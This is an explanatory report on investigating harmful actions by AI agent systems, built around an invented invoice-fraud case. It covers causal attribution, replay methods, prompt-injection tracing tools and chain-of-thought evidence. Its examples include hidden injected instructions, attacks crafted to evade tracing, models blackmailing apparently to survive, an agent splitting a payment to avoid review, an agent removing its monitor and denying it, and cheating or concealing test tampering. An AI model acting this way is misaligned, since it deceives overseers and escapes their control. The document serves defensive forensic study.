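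A suspected step may still be the cause even if an attempted repair fails. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested each hypothesis about a failure by changing a plan or an instruction and running the system three times. Depending on the set of tasks, the reruns validated 15% to 35% of the hypotheses, refuted 14% to 24% and left 29% to 67% inconclusive. Agents often failed to carry out the changed instruction. For example, testing one hypothesis required a browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no tool for that. After the researchers added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, the method solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

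Ma and colleagues also found failures that any of several repairs could fix, so a successful repair does not rule out other causes. Three runs are also very few. If none of them is harmful, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate of harm extends up to 56%.

Some published repair rates include repairs that were predicted rather than replayed. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) reports repairing 555 of 1,299 failures. The changed steps were rerun only on programming tasks, which account for 201 of the repairs. For the other 354, the system predicted what would have happened. A prediction may help investigators choose what to replay, but it does not test the hypothesis.

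To test the waiver, the investigator has to change a setting instead of a step. *DAAF* (2026) does this by replacing editable parts of an agent system and running the task again. On a set of telecom tasks, its replacements fixed 63% of the failures but caused 3% of the previously successful tasks to fail. An investigator who recommends restoring the check below $10,000 should likewise replay ordinary payments to see how many the check would block or delay.

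### When either of two events would have been enough

These comparisons apply what lawyers call the but-for test, under which an event is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The test fails under overdetermination, when several events would each have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose the company uses two reader agents, A and B, and each copies the false account number from the email to memory. As with a duplicate write by a single agent, removing only one of the writes would not have prevented the loss, so neither passes the test, although removing both would have prevented it.

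An attacker could spread a harmful act across interchangeable agents until no single one passes the test. Sardianos and colleagues call this "attribution laundering."

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, offers a way to handle such cases. Halpern and Judea Pearl had published the first version of the definition in 2001. In the modified version, an event or group of events X is an actual cause of a harm φ if three conditions hold:

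1. X and φ both happened.
2. There is a set of other events, W, such that changing X while keeping W exactly as it was would have prevented φ.
3. X contains nothing unnecessary, so no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

In symbols, the second condition is:

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

M is a model of how the events depend on each other, and u stands for the background circumstances. The arrows set X to a value x′ that it did not have in the incident, and W to the values w that it did have. The sign ⊨ means the statement to its right is true in the model, and ¬φ means the harm does not happen. If W is empty and X is a single event, this is the but-for test.

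When A and B have both written the number, changing A's write while keeping B's does not prevent the loss, because B's write still misdirects the payment. Preventing the loss requires changing both writes, so the two together are the cause, and each is "part of a cause". Halpern's example is a forest fire that lightning and a dropped match would each have been enough to start.

The answer is different if one event pre-empted the other. Suppose B writes the account number only if it is not already in memory. A writes it first, so B writes nothing. Without A's write, B would have written it, so A's write still fails the but-for test. But if the investigator removes A's write while holding fixed the fact that B wrote nothing, the money does not go to the fraudster. So A's write is a cause, and B's behaviour is not. Halpern illustrates this with Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle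 that Suzy's rock hits first.

An investigator can run this test in a replay. HANSARD, a design by Sardianos and colleagues, suppresses A in the replay while pinning B to its recorded inaction. Event X counts as a cause if the lower end of the 95% interval for the drop in harm exceeds a threshold that the investigator declares. The report also states how many agents the replay had to pin to inaction, which is one here.

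Trying every possible W may take too long, so the investigator limits its size. Sardianos and colleagues insist that finding no cause within that limit does not clear anyone. For example, if both reader agents wrote the number, testing each separately would find no cause.

The result also depends on how much detail the model of events contains. Suppose the trace shows that the payer agent retrieved A's entry and not B's. If the model includes retrieval, the investigator can hold fixed that the payer agent did not use B's entry. Removing A's write then prevents the loss, so A's write becomes a cause by itself. Halpern treats this as an advantage, because the model should contain the details that matter to the question. In a dispute, however, A's supplier and B's supplier could each argue for the model that suits them. Halpern knows of no convincing argument that any definition of causation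 is the right one, and aims only to show that this one is useful.

### Measuring and dividing joint causation

HANSARD also includes a measure called the synergy residual, which compares the effect of suppressing all the agents together with the effects of suppressing them one at a time:

ρ = (v(all) − Σv(each)) / v(all)

Here v is the drop in the probability of harm when the replay suppresses an agent or group of agents by skipping their calls. The remaining agents can compensate for the missing ones. The formula applies only if v(all), the drop when every agent is suppressed, is above zero.

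The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the total effect among the agents. To calculate it, investigators remove the agents one after another in every possible order, record how much each removal reduces the harm, and average the results for each agent.

In a system where the harm always occurs unless a suppression prevents it, two agents can be redundant or in series. Redundant agents can each cause the harm alone, like the two reader agents. Agents in series are both needed to cause it, as when a reader agent writes the false number and a payer agent uses it.

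| | Two redundant agents | Two agents in series |
|---|---|---|
| Drop when only A is suppressed | 0 | 1 |
| Drop when only B is suppressed | 0 | 1 |
| Drop when both are suppressed | 1 | 1 |
| Synergy residual | (1 − 0 − 0)/1 = 1 | (1 − 1 − 1)/1 = −1 |
| A's contribution if removed first, then if removed second | 0, then 1 | 1, then 0 |
| Shapley value of each agent | ½ | ½ |

The Shapley value is the same when two agents work in series, where repairing either would have prevented the loss, and when they are redundant, where the company would have had to repair both. The residual distinguishes these cases but does not assign responsibility to anyone, so Sardianos and colleagues report both values. They also note that no formal measure reliably matches people's judgments of responsibility.

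Estimates of Shapley values can be accurate. In Shah's second artificial model, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. The estimated values were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about zero for a third. They added up to 0.909, and the true total was 0.91. Testing one step at a time had given the steps credit that added up to more than the total.

The shares are hard to interpret because they depend on how the investigator divides up the system. Suppose the supplier of the reader agent splits it into one agent that opens emails and another that writes to memory, both in series with the payer agent. Each of the three agents now gets a third, so the supplier's combined share rises from a half to two thirds, although the software does the same thing as before.

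Suppression can also give a share to an agent that did nothing wrong. If all four agents in the purchasing system are needed for any payment, suppressing any one of them prevents the loss. The residual is then (1 − 4)/1 = −3, and each agent gets a quarter, including the coordinating agent, which only passed on the invoices. Suppressing that agent would have prevented the fraud only because no supplier would have been paid. Replacing an agent's action with the correct one is a better test of whether its mistake mattered, but someone has to decide what the agent should have done.

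The same problem appears when an investigator divides the harm between the hidden text and the missing check. With the counts from the 300 replays, and no harm when the replay changes both, the 96 points split into 54 for the text and 42 for the check. If the clerk would have phoned the supplier only half the time, the split becomes 76 and 20, so an assumption about one employee more than halves the check's share. Even a consistent formula for dividing the harm cannot settle such assumptions or establish who had a duty to prevent the loss.

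Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has calibrated the residual, so there is no evidence for what value should raise suspicion in a real system. Nor has anyone studied it on systems that are partly redundant and partly in series, where it can fail to reveal redundancy. For example, suppose two redundant reader agents are followed by one payer agent. Suppressing the payer agent prevents the harm, but suppressing either reader alone does not, so the residual is (1 − 1)/1 = 0. It would also be 0 if the payer agent had caused the harm alone. The Shapley values differ between the two cases. The payer agent gets two thirds in the first and everything in the second.

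A high residual is not evidence of intent. A company may run interchangeable agents so that work continues when one fails. If all of them make the same mistake, the residual will be as high as if someone had deliberately tried to spread the blame.

### What can make a replay misleading or impossible

A replay may leave out something that nobody thought to record. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tool calls sometimes fail at random. They restored each state and continued it with a fixed script in place of a model. The restored copies matched the saved states byte for byte, but the continuations differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The saved states did not include the system's position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which calls failed. Once they recorded and restored that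 position too, every continuation matched.

Five restored copies of each state always agreed with each other, even where they all differed from the original, so agreement among replays does not prove that they are faithful. The final result of the task was also the same in every run, so comparing only outcomes would have missed the problem. In a second environment, the software ignored a restored database without an error message because it was still using a copy in memory.

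Pakhomov and Nijkamp want every replay study to measure how well an unchanged replay agrees with the original run. They found no report of this measurement for any method they reviewed, including those of Shah, of Ma and colleagues, and of Bonagiri and colleagues. An investigator has only one original run of the $9,400 payment to compare with, so replaying ordinary payments from the same morning would be a useful extra check. A faithful copy of the system should send them to the right accounts.

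Investigators may be unable to reproduce a run word for word when another company hosts the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests, with the same random seed, to a model hosted by another company, and none of the four answers they could compare matched, while all 34 calls matched on a server they controlled. The sample is small. Even without an exact replay, investigators can still compare rates of harm, as long as they test the model involved in the incident.

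If the provider has changed or withdrawn the model used in the incident, Sardianos and colleagues recommend making no causal claim, because an uncertainty interval would give a false impression of precision. The investigator can still report what the trace shows.

Even with the right model, the computing required limits what investigators can test. If each run processed 286,000 tokens, the median length of the records in Raj and colleagues' harder test set, the 300 replays would need about 86 million tokens. Computing exact Shapley values takes far more runs, because it requires a result for every possible group of agents. Four agents form 16 groups, counting the one with no agents, so 100 runs per group would total 1,600. Ten agents would require more than 100,000. Shah's program avoids this by sampling some of the possible orders, but its intervals are wider as a result.

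A large effect takes far fewer runs to detect than a small one. If 19 of 20 runs caused harm when replayed as recorded, and none of 20 did with the hidden text removed, the 95% confidence intervals for the rate of harm would be 76% to 99% and 0% to 16%. But if a change lowered the rate only from 50% to 40%, the investigator would need nearly 400 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

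## Telling an attack from a fault or a model's own choice

The investigator who replayed the $9,400 payment already suspected the hidden text, and the replays showed that it changed the outcome. Many inquiries instead begin with a harmful action and several possible causes. The company needs to know which cause is the right one because each calls for a different response. It would report fraud to the bank and the police, and a broken payment tool to the tool's vendor. If the model misdirects money unprompted, the company may need a different model or tighter limits.

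### Seven explanations for the same harmful action

| Explanation | Evidence to expect | What would count against it | Commonly mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | An instruction in an email, page or file that the agent read before acting, and an action that matches it | The action is just as frequent when the investigator reruns the incident without the text | The model's own choice, if the log omits what the agent read |
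| Poisoned memory or tool description | A stored entry or an altered description of a tool that leads back to an outsider, perhaps weeks earlier | The action recurs with clean memory and the original descriptions | A software fault, because the current session contains nothing hostile |
| Stolen credentials | Requests under the agent's key that its harness never sent | An intact harness record that matches every request | A misbehaving agent |
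| Misconfiguration | A permission or setting that allowed the action against the company's intentions | The settings in force matched what the company had decided | The model's disobedience |
| Instruction from the user | A request in the user's authenticated session that covers the action | A complete record of the session without such a request | Prompt injection, or another agent's message that the log labels "user" |
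| Software fault | A correct request from the model that a tool or the harness then changed or repeated | The model's own output already contained the error | The model's error |
| Unprompted choice by the model | An action that no instruction, stored text or setting called for, and that recurs from a clean start | The action disappears when the investigator removes one piece of outside text | Prompt injection, or a fault nobody has found yet |

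Several of these can be true at once. In the purchasing case, the loss began with an outsider's text, and the company's waiver allowed it to happen. The investigator should therefore record the origin of the harm separately from the conditions that allowed it.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun list a "null hypothesis" among the causes, in which there is no attack and a model working as designed produces a harmful result. This explanation is worth taking seriously because most of the damaging incidents in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* had no attacker.

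Ordinary faults can resemble sabotage. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes an agent that picks the wrong user ID out of a conversation. The next agent assumes the ID is valid and fetches the wrong person's accounts, so it may look as if someone redirected the request. Missing or outdated documents can also mislead an agent. *TRACE* (2026) presents a tool for diagnosing such faults. In a test on 60 traces, the tool identified the source of the problem with 72.7% accuracy.

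Agents also stray from their instructions when no one is attacking them. In *AgentTracer*, Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked 394 links between tool calls and the information behind them, all from runs without an injection. Their program flagged 38 as departures from the user's request. On manual review, 25 were real and 13 were false alarms. A departure is therefore a reason to investigate, but not by itself a sign of an attack.

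An investigator can also overlook an attack because the agent seems unreliable. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections, Claude Haiku 4.5 did what the attacker wanted in only 8.4% of attacked runs, but its success rate on the users' own tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. A company that saw only the failed tasks might blame the model.

Finding no hostile text does not prove that the model acted unprompted, because the recorder may have missed the text. Investigators need separate evidence for that conclusion, such as the same action recurring in reruns from a clean start. Explaining why the model would choose that action requires further methods.

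### Tracing harmful text by removing passages

A model's input may contain hundreds of passages from emails, web pages and memory. The simplest way to find the harmful one is to remove each passage in turn and measure how much less likely the model's output becomes. This reveals little when either of two passages would have been enough to cause the output. Testing each passage alone avoids that problem but misses passages that cause the output only in combination.

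Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, developed a method that handles both cases:

1. It splits the input into passages of, say, 100 words and divides these into groups.
2. It scores each group by how much it raises the probability of the output when added to various combinations of the other groups. This is an estimate of the Shapley value, with extra weight on the combinations in which the group mattered most.
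3. It keeps the five highest-scoring groups and discards the rest.
4. It halves the remaining groups and repeats the scoring until each group is a single passage.

The final score for each passage also uses the two simpler tests. In one experiment, two planted passages produced the harmful output only when both were present. TracLLM found 95% of the planted passages, while testing each passage alone found 14%.

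### Tracing by attention

Language models compute attention weights, numbers that determine how strongly each earlier word or part of a word influences the next one. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses these weights to rank passages by their influence on the output. Simply averaging all the weights in a passage works less well, because most words in an influential passage receive little attention, so AttnTrace averages only the five highest. Attention also spreads out when several passages support the same output, which makes each look less important, so AttnTrace repeats the measurement on 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the passages, and averages the scores.

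The following results are for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. In the instruction test, the researchers planted the same instruction five times in documents averaging about 11,000 words. In the document test, they added five false documents for each question to a store of 2.7 million, and the model received 50 documents from that store. Precision is the share of the passages the method named that were planted, and recall is the share of the planted passages that it named.

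| Method | Instructions: precision / recall | Time | False documents: precision / recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each passage in turn | 17% / 13% | 192 s | 24% / 24% | 33 s |
| Test each passage alone | 94% / 77% | 4 s | 87% / 87% | 2 s |
| TracLLM | 94% / 77% | 404 s | 89% / 89% | 144 s |
| AttnTrace | 99% / 81% | 22 s | 96% / 96% | 9 s |

Each method could name only five passages. An instruction that straddled two passages counted twice, so a recall of 100% was not always possible.

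Attention weights are available only to someone who can run the model. For closed models, Wang, Geng and colleagues fed the same input and output to Llama and used its attention weights. On GPT-5's outputs, this method found 92% of the planted passages, and removing the passages it identified cut the attack's success rate from 60% to zero. An investigator without access to a model's internals can use a different model to find suspect passages, then test them on the model involved in the incident.

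These methods rank passages by influence, which doesn't show whether anyone planted them. Wang, Zou and colleagues give the example of Google's AI Overviews, which suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because its input included a joke from Reddit. The methods also return five passages even if none is malicious. In the tests, the researchers already knew that an attack had succeeded.

### Poisoned documents and memories

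Many agents use retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents and adds the best matches to the model's input. A false statement may be enough to poison a document, even without an instruction. The investigator can use TracLLM or AttnTrace to find the influential passage, then check the store's history to see who added the document and when. If the store has changed since then, the investigator needs the version from the day of the incident. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) extends the search to a model's training files and compares several tracing methods, including RAGOrigin, which was designed for misinformation in retrieval systems.

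The same approach works on an agent's memory. Wang, Zou and colleagues planted three malicious entries in the memory of a healthcare agent, which retrieved 50 entries for each request. TracLLM flagged five entries, including all three malicious ones, and removing those five cut the attack's success rate from 93% to zero. It is harder to establish how an entry got into memory, since the agent may have written it in an earlier session.

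Asking a model which passages it relied on is quick but easy to sabotage. GPT-4o correctly cited 88% of the false documents in the document test. The figure fell to 50% when each false document included an instruction not to cite it.

### Newer methods that follow tool calls

TracLLM and AttnTrace explain one output at a time, but an attack on an agent may involve several tool calls mixed in with legitimate work. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which looks for three routes from untrusted text to a sensitive action. The agent may copy or reword the text in the action, be influenced by the text without repeating it, or store the text and use it in a later session. To detect the second route, NeuroTaint checks whether the agent would still have taken the action if the suspect text had been neutral.

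AgentTracer, the program by Yao and colleagues, works backwards from the harmful action. It turns the user's request into a set of permitted actions, targets and conditions, then marks the tool calls that fall outside this set and traces them to their source. If the source is outside content, AgentTracer reports an injection. Otherwise it reports none, because the agent may have misunderstood the task. For the $9,400 payment, the user asked the system to pay invoices, so AgentTracer would mark a change of bank details as outside the request and trace it to the email.

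Yao and colleagues compared AgentTracer with seven alternatives on 100 successful attacks, hidden among records of 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 ordinary tool calls. Five of the eight results were:

| Method | Found where the malicious text entered | Share of steps named that belonged to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| AgentTracer | 94% | 93% |
| AgentArmor, another tracer | 76% | 54% |
| OpenAI's Codex agent, reading the logs directly | 70% | 51% |
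| Agent-BOM, the graph by Li and colleagues | 43% | 46% |
| NeuroTaint | 40% | 91% |

Yao and colleagues ran all the methods themselves and rebuilt some whose full code was unavailable, which may have put the rival methods at a disadvantage. NeuroTaint did much better in its developers' own test of 400 scenarios, with 92% precision and 94% recall. That test measured how well it detected whether untrusted text had reached a sensitive action. In Yao and colleagues' comparison, NeuroTaint also detected 98% of the attacks but often identified the wrong entry point.

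Neither program needs much computation. NeuroTaint adds about a quarter of a second per run. AgentTracer examines only the part of the log around the harmful action. Having a model analyse the whole history instead took 31% more time and was slightly less accurate.

AgentTracer's rule for recognising an injection might lead it to report an attack where there was only a mistake. If the reader agent had opened a genuine letter from the supplier and copied the account number wrongly, the trail would lead from a wrong payment back to outside content, as it would after an injection. Yao and colleagues measured false alarms for individual links, but not how often the program would wrongly call a whole incident an attack.

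### Attackers who try to evade tracing

An attacker who knows how AttnTrace works might write text that influences the model without attracting its attention. Wang, Geng and colleagues tested this by automatically searching for wording that produced the attacker's answer while drawing as little of the model's attention as possible. AttnTrace still found the text in every successful attack. The test used one small model and a single malicious passage at the end of the input, so it shows only that evasion was hard in that setting.

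When an instruction was split across four passages and AttnTrace could name five, it found 77% to 87% of the pieces, depending on the dataset. Allowing it to name ten raised this to between 88% and 98%, but more than half of the passages it named then contained no part of the instruction. An investigator can accept those false positives when deciding what to read.

TracLLM provably finds the passages responsible for an output if it is allowed to name enough of them. The proof covers cases where any one of those passages is enough to produce the output, or where all of them are necessary. It also assumes that the output depends on nothing else. A real agent's behaviour often doesn't meet these conditions.

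Yao and colleagues did not test AgentTracer against an attacker trying to mislead it. The program uses the agent's written reasoning to connect tool calls, so text that distorted the reasoning might also distort the result. When they replaced those connections with the order of the calls, AgentTracer found 74% of entry points, down from 91%.

### Why a hidden instruction does not prove that the agent obeyed it

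Hidden instructions are common enough that an agent may come across one by chance. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources for phrases typical of such instructions. Of 31,206 matches, they confirmed 15,387 as instructions meant for AI systems. About 70% of these were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. Many of the other matches were tutorials or articles about prompt injection. Google also found harmless examples in research papers when it scanned the web.

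A real instruction to an AI system may not be an attempt at fraud. About 4,000 of the confirmed instructions were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, and about 3,000 to detect automated visitors. The page's owner may also not have written the instruction. About 18% of the instructions in the main web collection were in third-party material such as job postings, and another 2% were in comments and similar posts.

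Most such instructions also fail. Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models on web pages with embedded instructions, and no model obeyed in more than about 8% of trials. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which skilled attackers did no better. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and between 0.5% and 8.5% succeeded, depending on the model. An attack usually counted as a success only if it caused the harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's reply.

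*Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) finds that an attack tends to stay invisible when the agent returns to the user's task afterwards, so a normal-looking reply does not rule out the hidden text as the cause either. An investigator would expect the coordinating agent's positive report about the invoices with or without an attack.

Different ways of judging whether an agent obeyed an attacker can give different answers. In *INFUSE*, a language model judged that the agent did what the attacker wanted in 19.6% of attacked runs, while a rule-based check gave 15.4%. An investigator should decide which specific action counts as obeying before looking at the results.

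To show that the agent acted on the text, the investigator must first show that the model received it before making the harmful decision. A distinctive match between the text and the action is stronger evidence, especially if they share a detail, such as an account number, that appears nowhere else. The decisive test is to replay the incident on the same model, replacing the instruction with harmless text, and see whether the harmful action becomes much rarer.

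### Ruling out the alternatives for the $9,400 payment

The investigator can exclude several explanations from the records alone:

- Stolen credentials: the payment reference at the bank matches a transfer request in the harness's log, so the payer agent sent it.
- Software fault: the request already contained the fraudster's account number, so the payment tool did not alter it.
- Instruction from the user: the session contains a request to pay invoices but none to change a supplier's bank details.
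- An older poisoned memory: the false account number first appears in shared memory just after the reader agent opened the email.

The waiver below $10,000 was deliberate, and the system applied it as intended, so it was not a misconfiguration in the table's sense, though it is still a likely root cause. The replays are also evidence against the model having made the choice unprompted, because the harm did not occur when the hidden text was removed.

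The remaining explanation is an attack through the email, but the investigator still does not know whether the reader agent obeyed an instruction or believed a false claim. To find out, the investigator can run another replay, replacing the hidden text with an ordinary visible sentence stating that the supplier has a new account. The sentence includes the same account number but no instruction.

Suppose 90 of 100 runs still end in a payment to the fraudster. A plain forged letter would then have worked about as well as one with the hidden instruction. Filtering out hidden instructions would not solve the problem, so the company should verify every change of bank details with the supplier. If only five runs end that way, the instruction or its placement made the difference, and separating instructions from other content would help. Both cases are fraud, but only the second supports calling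 it a prompt injection in the strict sense.

None of these tests identifies the fraudster. The email vendor may know which account sent the message, but the fraudster could have taken over the supplier's real account.

### When an unknown agent carries out the attack

When someone else's agent attacks a company's systems, the company sees the incoming requests but not the prompts, the model or the person behind them. It may not even know that an agent sent the requests.

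Some websites hide instructions in their pages to detect AI visitors. A visitor that follows an instruction people cannot see on the screen is probably software that uses a language model. Ignoring the instruction doesn't show what the visitor is. It could be a person or any kind of software, since the models in Khodayari and colleagues' tests ignored most of these instructions.

The model, the harness and the operator leave different clues, and each can mislead:

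| To identify | Possible clues | Why they can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Wording, typical mistakes, answers to test questions | Different models can write alike, instructions can change a model's style, and one agent may use several models |
| The harness | Default file names, request formats, the order and timing of tool calls | Many people may use the same public harness, and an attacker can imitate it |
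| The operator | Accounts with the model provider, payment records, rented servers, reused keys | The accounts may be stolen or resold, or an outsider may have hijacked an innocent company's agent |

If investigators seize the attacker's server, they may find the harness's files and perhaps the model. With the model's weights, they can use fingerprinting, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe as a way to test whether one model derives from another. This could link a modified model to the public model it came from, but thousands of people may have downloaded the public one.

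A test that recognises a model from its behaviour can be accurate, yet most of its identifications can be wrong if few of the sessions tested come from that model. Suppose the test recognises 95% of sessions from model X and wrongly flags 5% of sessions from other models. If 20 of 1,000 suspicious sessions come from model X, the test correctly flags 19 of them. It also flags 49 of the other 980, so 49 of its 68 identifications (72%) are wrong. The same problem affects any search for a rare source, and it gets worse if the attacker uses a model that was not available when the test was developed.

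The error rate for naming operators is harder to measure. Investigators can count their mistakes only when the truth later comes out, for example through a provider's records or a confession, and those cases may be easier to attribute than the rest. So a company should be wary of a percentage attached to an operator's name unless it knows which cases the figure comes from.

The strongest link is a match between records that the victim and the model provider kept independently. If the victim's log contains an unusual command at 14:03:07 and the provider's log shows a model producing the same command a second earlier, the provider can look up the account. Several such matches would make coincidence very unlikely. This method only works if the provider cooperates and still has the logs, and it fails if the attacker runs an open model on their own hardware.

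Even a correct match identifies an account, not necessarily the person who wanted the attack. The account's owner may be a victim of prompt injection, like the company in the purchasing case. Or perhaps nobody ordered the attack. Investigators also have to consider that possibility when agents get out of a test, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face intrusion.

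## Establishing why the model acted as it did

In the replays of the $9,400 payment, removing the hidden text stopped the fraud. Some harmful acts have no such outside cause, and the investigator has to find out what in the model led to them. In a variant of the invented case, a supplier mistakenly bills the company twice for an $18,800 order. A clerk has to confirm any payment of $10,000 or more and would have noticed the duplicate. Without being told to, the payer agent splits the second bill into two payments of $9,400, which need no confirmation.

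The agent may have done this to avoid review, to save time, or because it mistakenly thought $10,000 was the largest payment the bank accepts. The company might switch models if the agent was avoiding review, speed up confirmations if it was saving time, or write clearer instructions if it misunderstood the limit.

Researchers call such explanations motives. The word can mean a tendency that predicts when a model will act in a certain way, and it need not imply feelings or awareness.

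### Five kinds of evidence, ranked

The ranking below favours evidence that does not depend on the model's own words:

| Rank | Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Behaviour when the investigator changes the situation | Which features of the situation the act depends on | One change can have several effects |
| 2 | Measurements inside the model | Whether the model had settled on an act before it wrote down reasons | Needs the model's weights, and the signals are hard to interpret |
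| 3 | Training records | Where a tendency came from | Cannot show that the tendency caused this particular act |
| 4 | Chain of thought, the text a model writes before it acts or answers | Which explanations are worth testing | Can omit what mattered and include what did not |
| 5 | Answers to later questions | How the model describes the act afterwards | Answers change with the wording of the question |

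Investigators should still read the chain of thought first, because it is quick and suggests what to test. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson (2026) investigated four cases of suspicious behaviour in test environments. They found that reading the reasoning was a key first step, but that changing the prompt or the environment was by far their most effective way to check an explanation.

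### What reasoning text leaves out

If the payer agent wrote that two smaller payments would need no confirmation, the investigator has good reason to test whether it was avoiding review. Reasoning that never mentions confirmation is only weak evidence that confirmation played no part.

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's reasoning omits something that influenced its answer. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as a county vote on resettling refugees, along with a clue to the user's view. The clue appeared in either the user's message or a tool result, as either a plain summary or raw material such as emails. A separate model judged whether each answer took the user's side and whether the reasoning stated a decision to do so.

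In all 15 models, this decision appeared in the reasoning less often when the clue came through a tool, even though the wording was identical. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The decision also appeared less often when the model had to infer the user's view from raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

The share of all answers that follow the clue without acknowledging it is

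U = F × (1 − S)

where F is the share of answers that follow the clue, and S is the share of those whose reasoning states the decision. If F were 50% and S were 40%, 30% of all answers would follow the clue silently. The experiment covered opinions and not actions such as payments. But agents get much of their information through tools, where the reasoning was least informative.

Apparent contradictions between an agent's reasoning and its actions also need checking. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared two ways of extracting an agent's stated conclusion from its reasoning, a simple phrase search and an explicit tag marking the decision. The rates of mismatch between conclusion and action measured by the two methods differed by about a factor of ten. An investigator who finds that an agent "said one thing and did another" should first reread the reasoning to confirm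 what the agent concluded.

Training can make a model's reasoning even less informative. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide that reasoning, so it is worth asking the provider whether it graded the model's reasoning during training.

### Finding which sentences changed the action

Resampling can turn reasoning text into better evidence. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested whether a sentence affected what a model did next:

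1. They cut the recorded reasoning just before the sentence.
2. They let the model continue from there, 100 times for each sentence, and looked for continuations that did not express the same idea.
3. If the idea came back later in the text, they cut there and resampled again until it stayed away.
4. They compared the actions in these runs with the actions when the sentence was present.

The third step matters because a model often returns to an idea after someone removes it. The size of the effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ:

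D = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/Q(a))

P(a) is the probability of action a without the idea, Q(a) is its probability with the sentence present, and the sum is over all possible actions. A value of zero means the sentence made no difference.

Macar and colleagues applied this to a test scenario in which models blackmail a man over an affair, apparently to protect themselves. They took 20 blackmail runs from each of four models. Some of the reasoning contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Sentences of this kind were the easiest to remove, and removing them had an effect of only about 0.001 to 0.003, where 0.003 would mean a shift from 50% to about 54% for two equally likely actions. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect.

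An investigator who had only read the transcripts might have reported self-preservation as the motive. The resampling shows that the sentences about survival had little effect on the model's actions, but the threat to the model was still in the prompt and could have influenced it without appearing in its reasoning. To test for that influence, an investigator would have to change the situation described in the prompt.

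Inserting a handwritten sentence into a model's reasoning is a poor substitute for resampling. When Macar and colleagues inserted doubts or ethical objections this way, the rate of blackmail hardly changed, and the models often ignored the insertions. Similar sentences that the models had generated at the same point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail.

Sometimes the influence is spread across many sentences of the reasoning. In another experiment, a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" made a model more likely to choose a wrong answer, even when its reasoning never mentioned the hint. Macar and colleagues chose 40 such pieces of reasoning, copied the first few sentences of each into a version of the question without the hint, and let the model finish. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with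 no sudden jump. They call this "nudged reasoning". If pressure to finish quickly had influenced the payer agent in this way, each step of its reasoning might look sensible.

### Asking the model afterwards

An agent's later explanation can depend on how the investigator asks for it. Aditya and Gerson had the model Kimi K2 Thinking find a secret number between 1 and 1,024 in at most 15 guesses, with feedback that was right only 70% of the time. The program's code revealed which file held the number, and the model often read the file instead of guessing. When asked afterwards whether this was a legitimate solution, it answered yes about 80% of the time, but never when the question presented the same behaviour in the third person.

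Taken alone, the first answer would suggest an honest misunderstanding of the rules and the second would suggest knowing misconduct, but neither establishes what caused the cheating. Denials are no more reliable. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed its own safety monitor and then told the user it had not (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, 2026). A false denial might come from an attempt to conceal the act, a faulty summary of earlier work, or a different understanding of what counted as removal, so the investigator has to explain the denial as well as the act.

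### Changing the situation

Aditya and Gerson's most detailed case shows how varying the situation can separate several motives. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. The company's documents included a legal review showing that its main client used the product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs, but never did so when the legal review contained nothing troubling.

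When the model had to justify its edits, it cited investor protection every time, legal compliance in 97% of cases and ethics in 84%. But removing the ethical problem from the documents had the largest effect, cutting warnings from 65% to 35%, while removing the risk to investors cut them only to 54%. So how often a model cites a reason is a poor guide to how much that reason affects its behavior, although the model did put human rights first when it had to rank its motives.

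Changing one feature at a time can miss a motive. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the warning rate only from 65% to 59%. After the researchers had removed several other reasons for a warning, the same move lowered it from 19% to 3%. The recipient also mattered. The model warned the board in 88% of runs but landlords in only 11%, a difference that a general objection to surveillance would not explain.

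In a second case, DeepSeek R1 found a note from "a previous instance" of itself saying that it had made a test too easy in order to keep models out of autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had seen anything suspicious, R1 answered no in 46.9% of runs. The rate fell to 7.4% when the note said that a whistleblowing developer had tampered with the test. R1 was not simply misunderstanding the question, because it hid the tampering in only one of 86 runs when the earlier instance had done it for fun.

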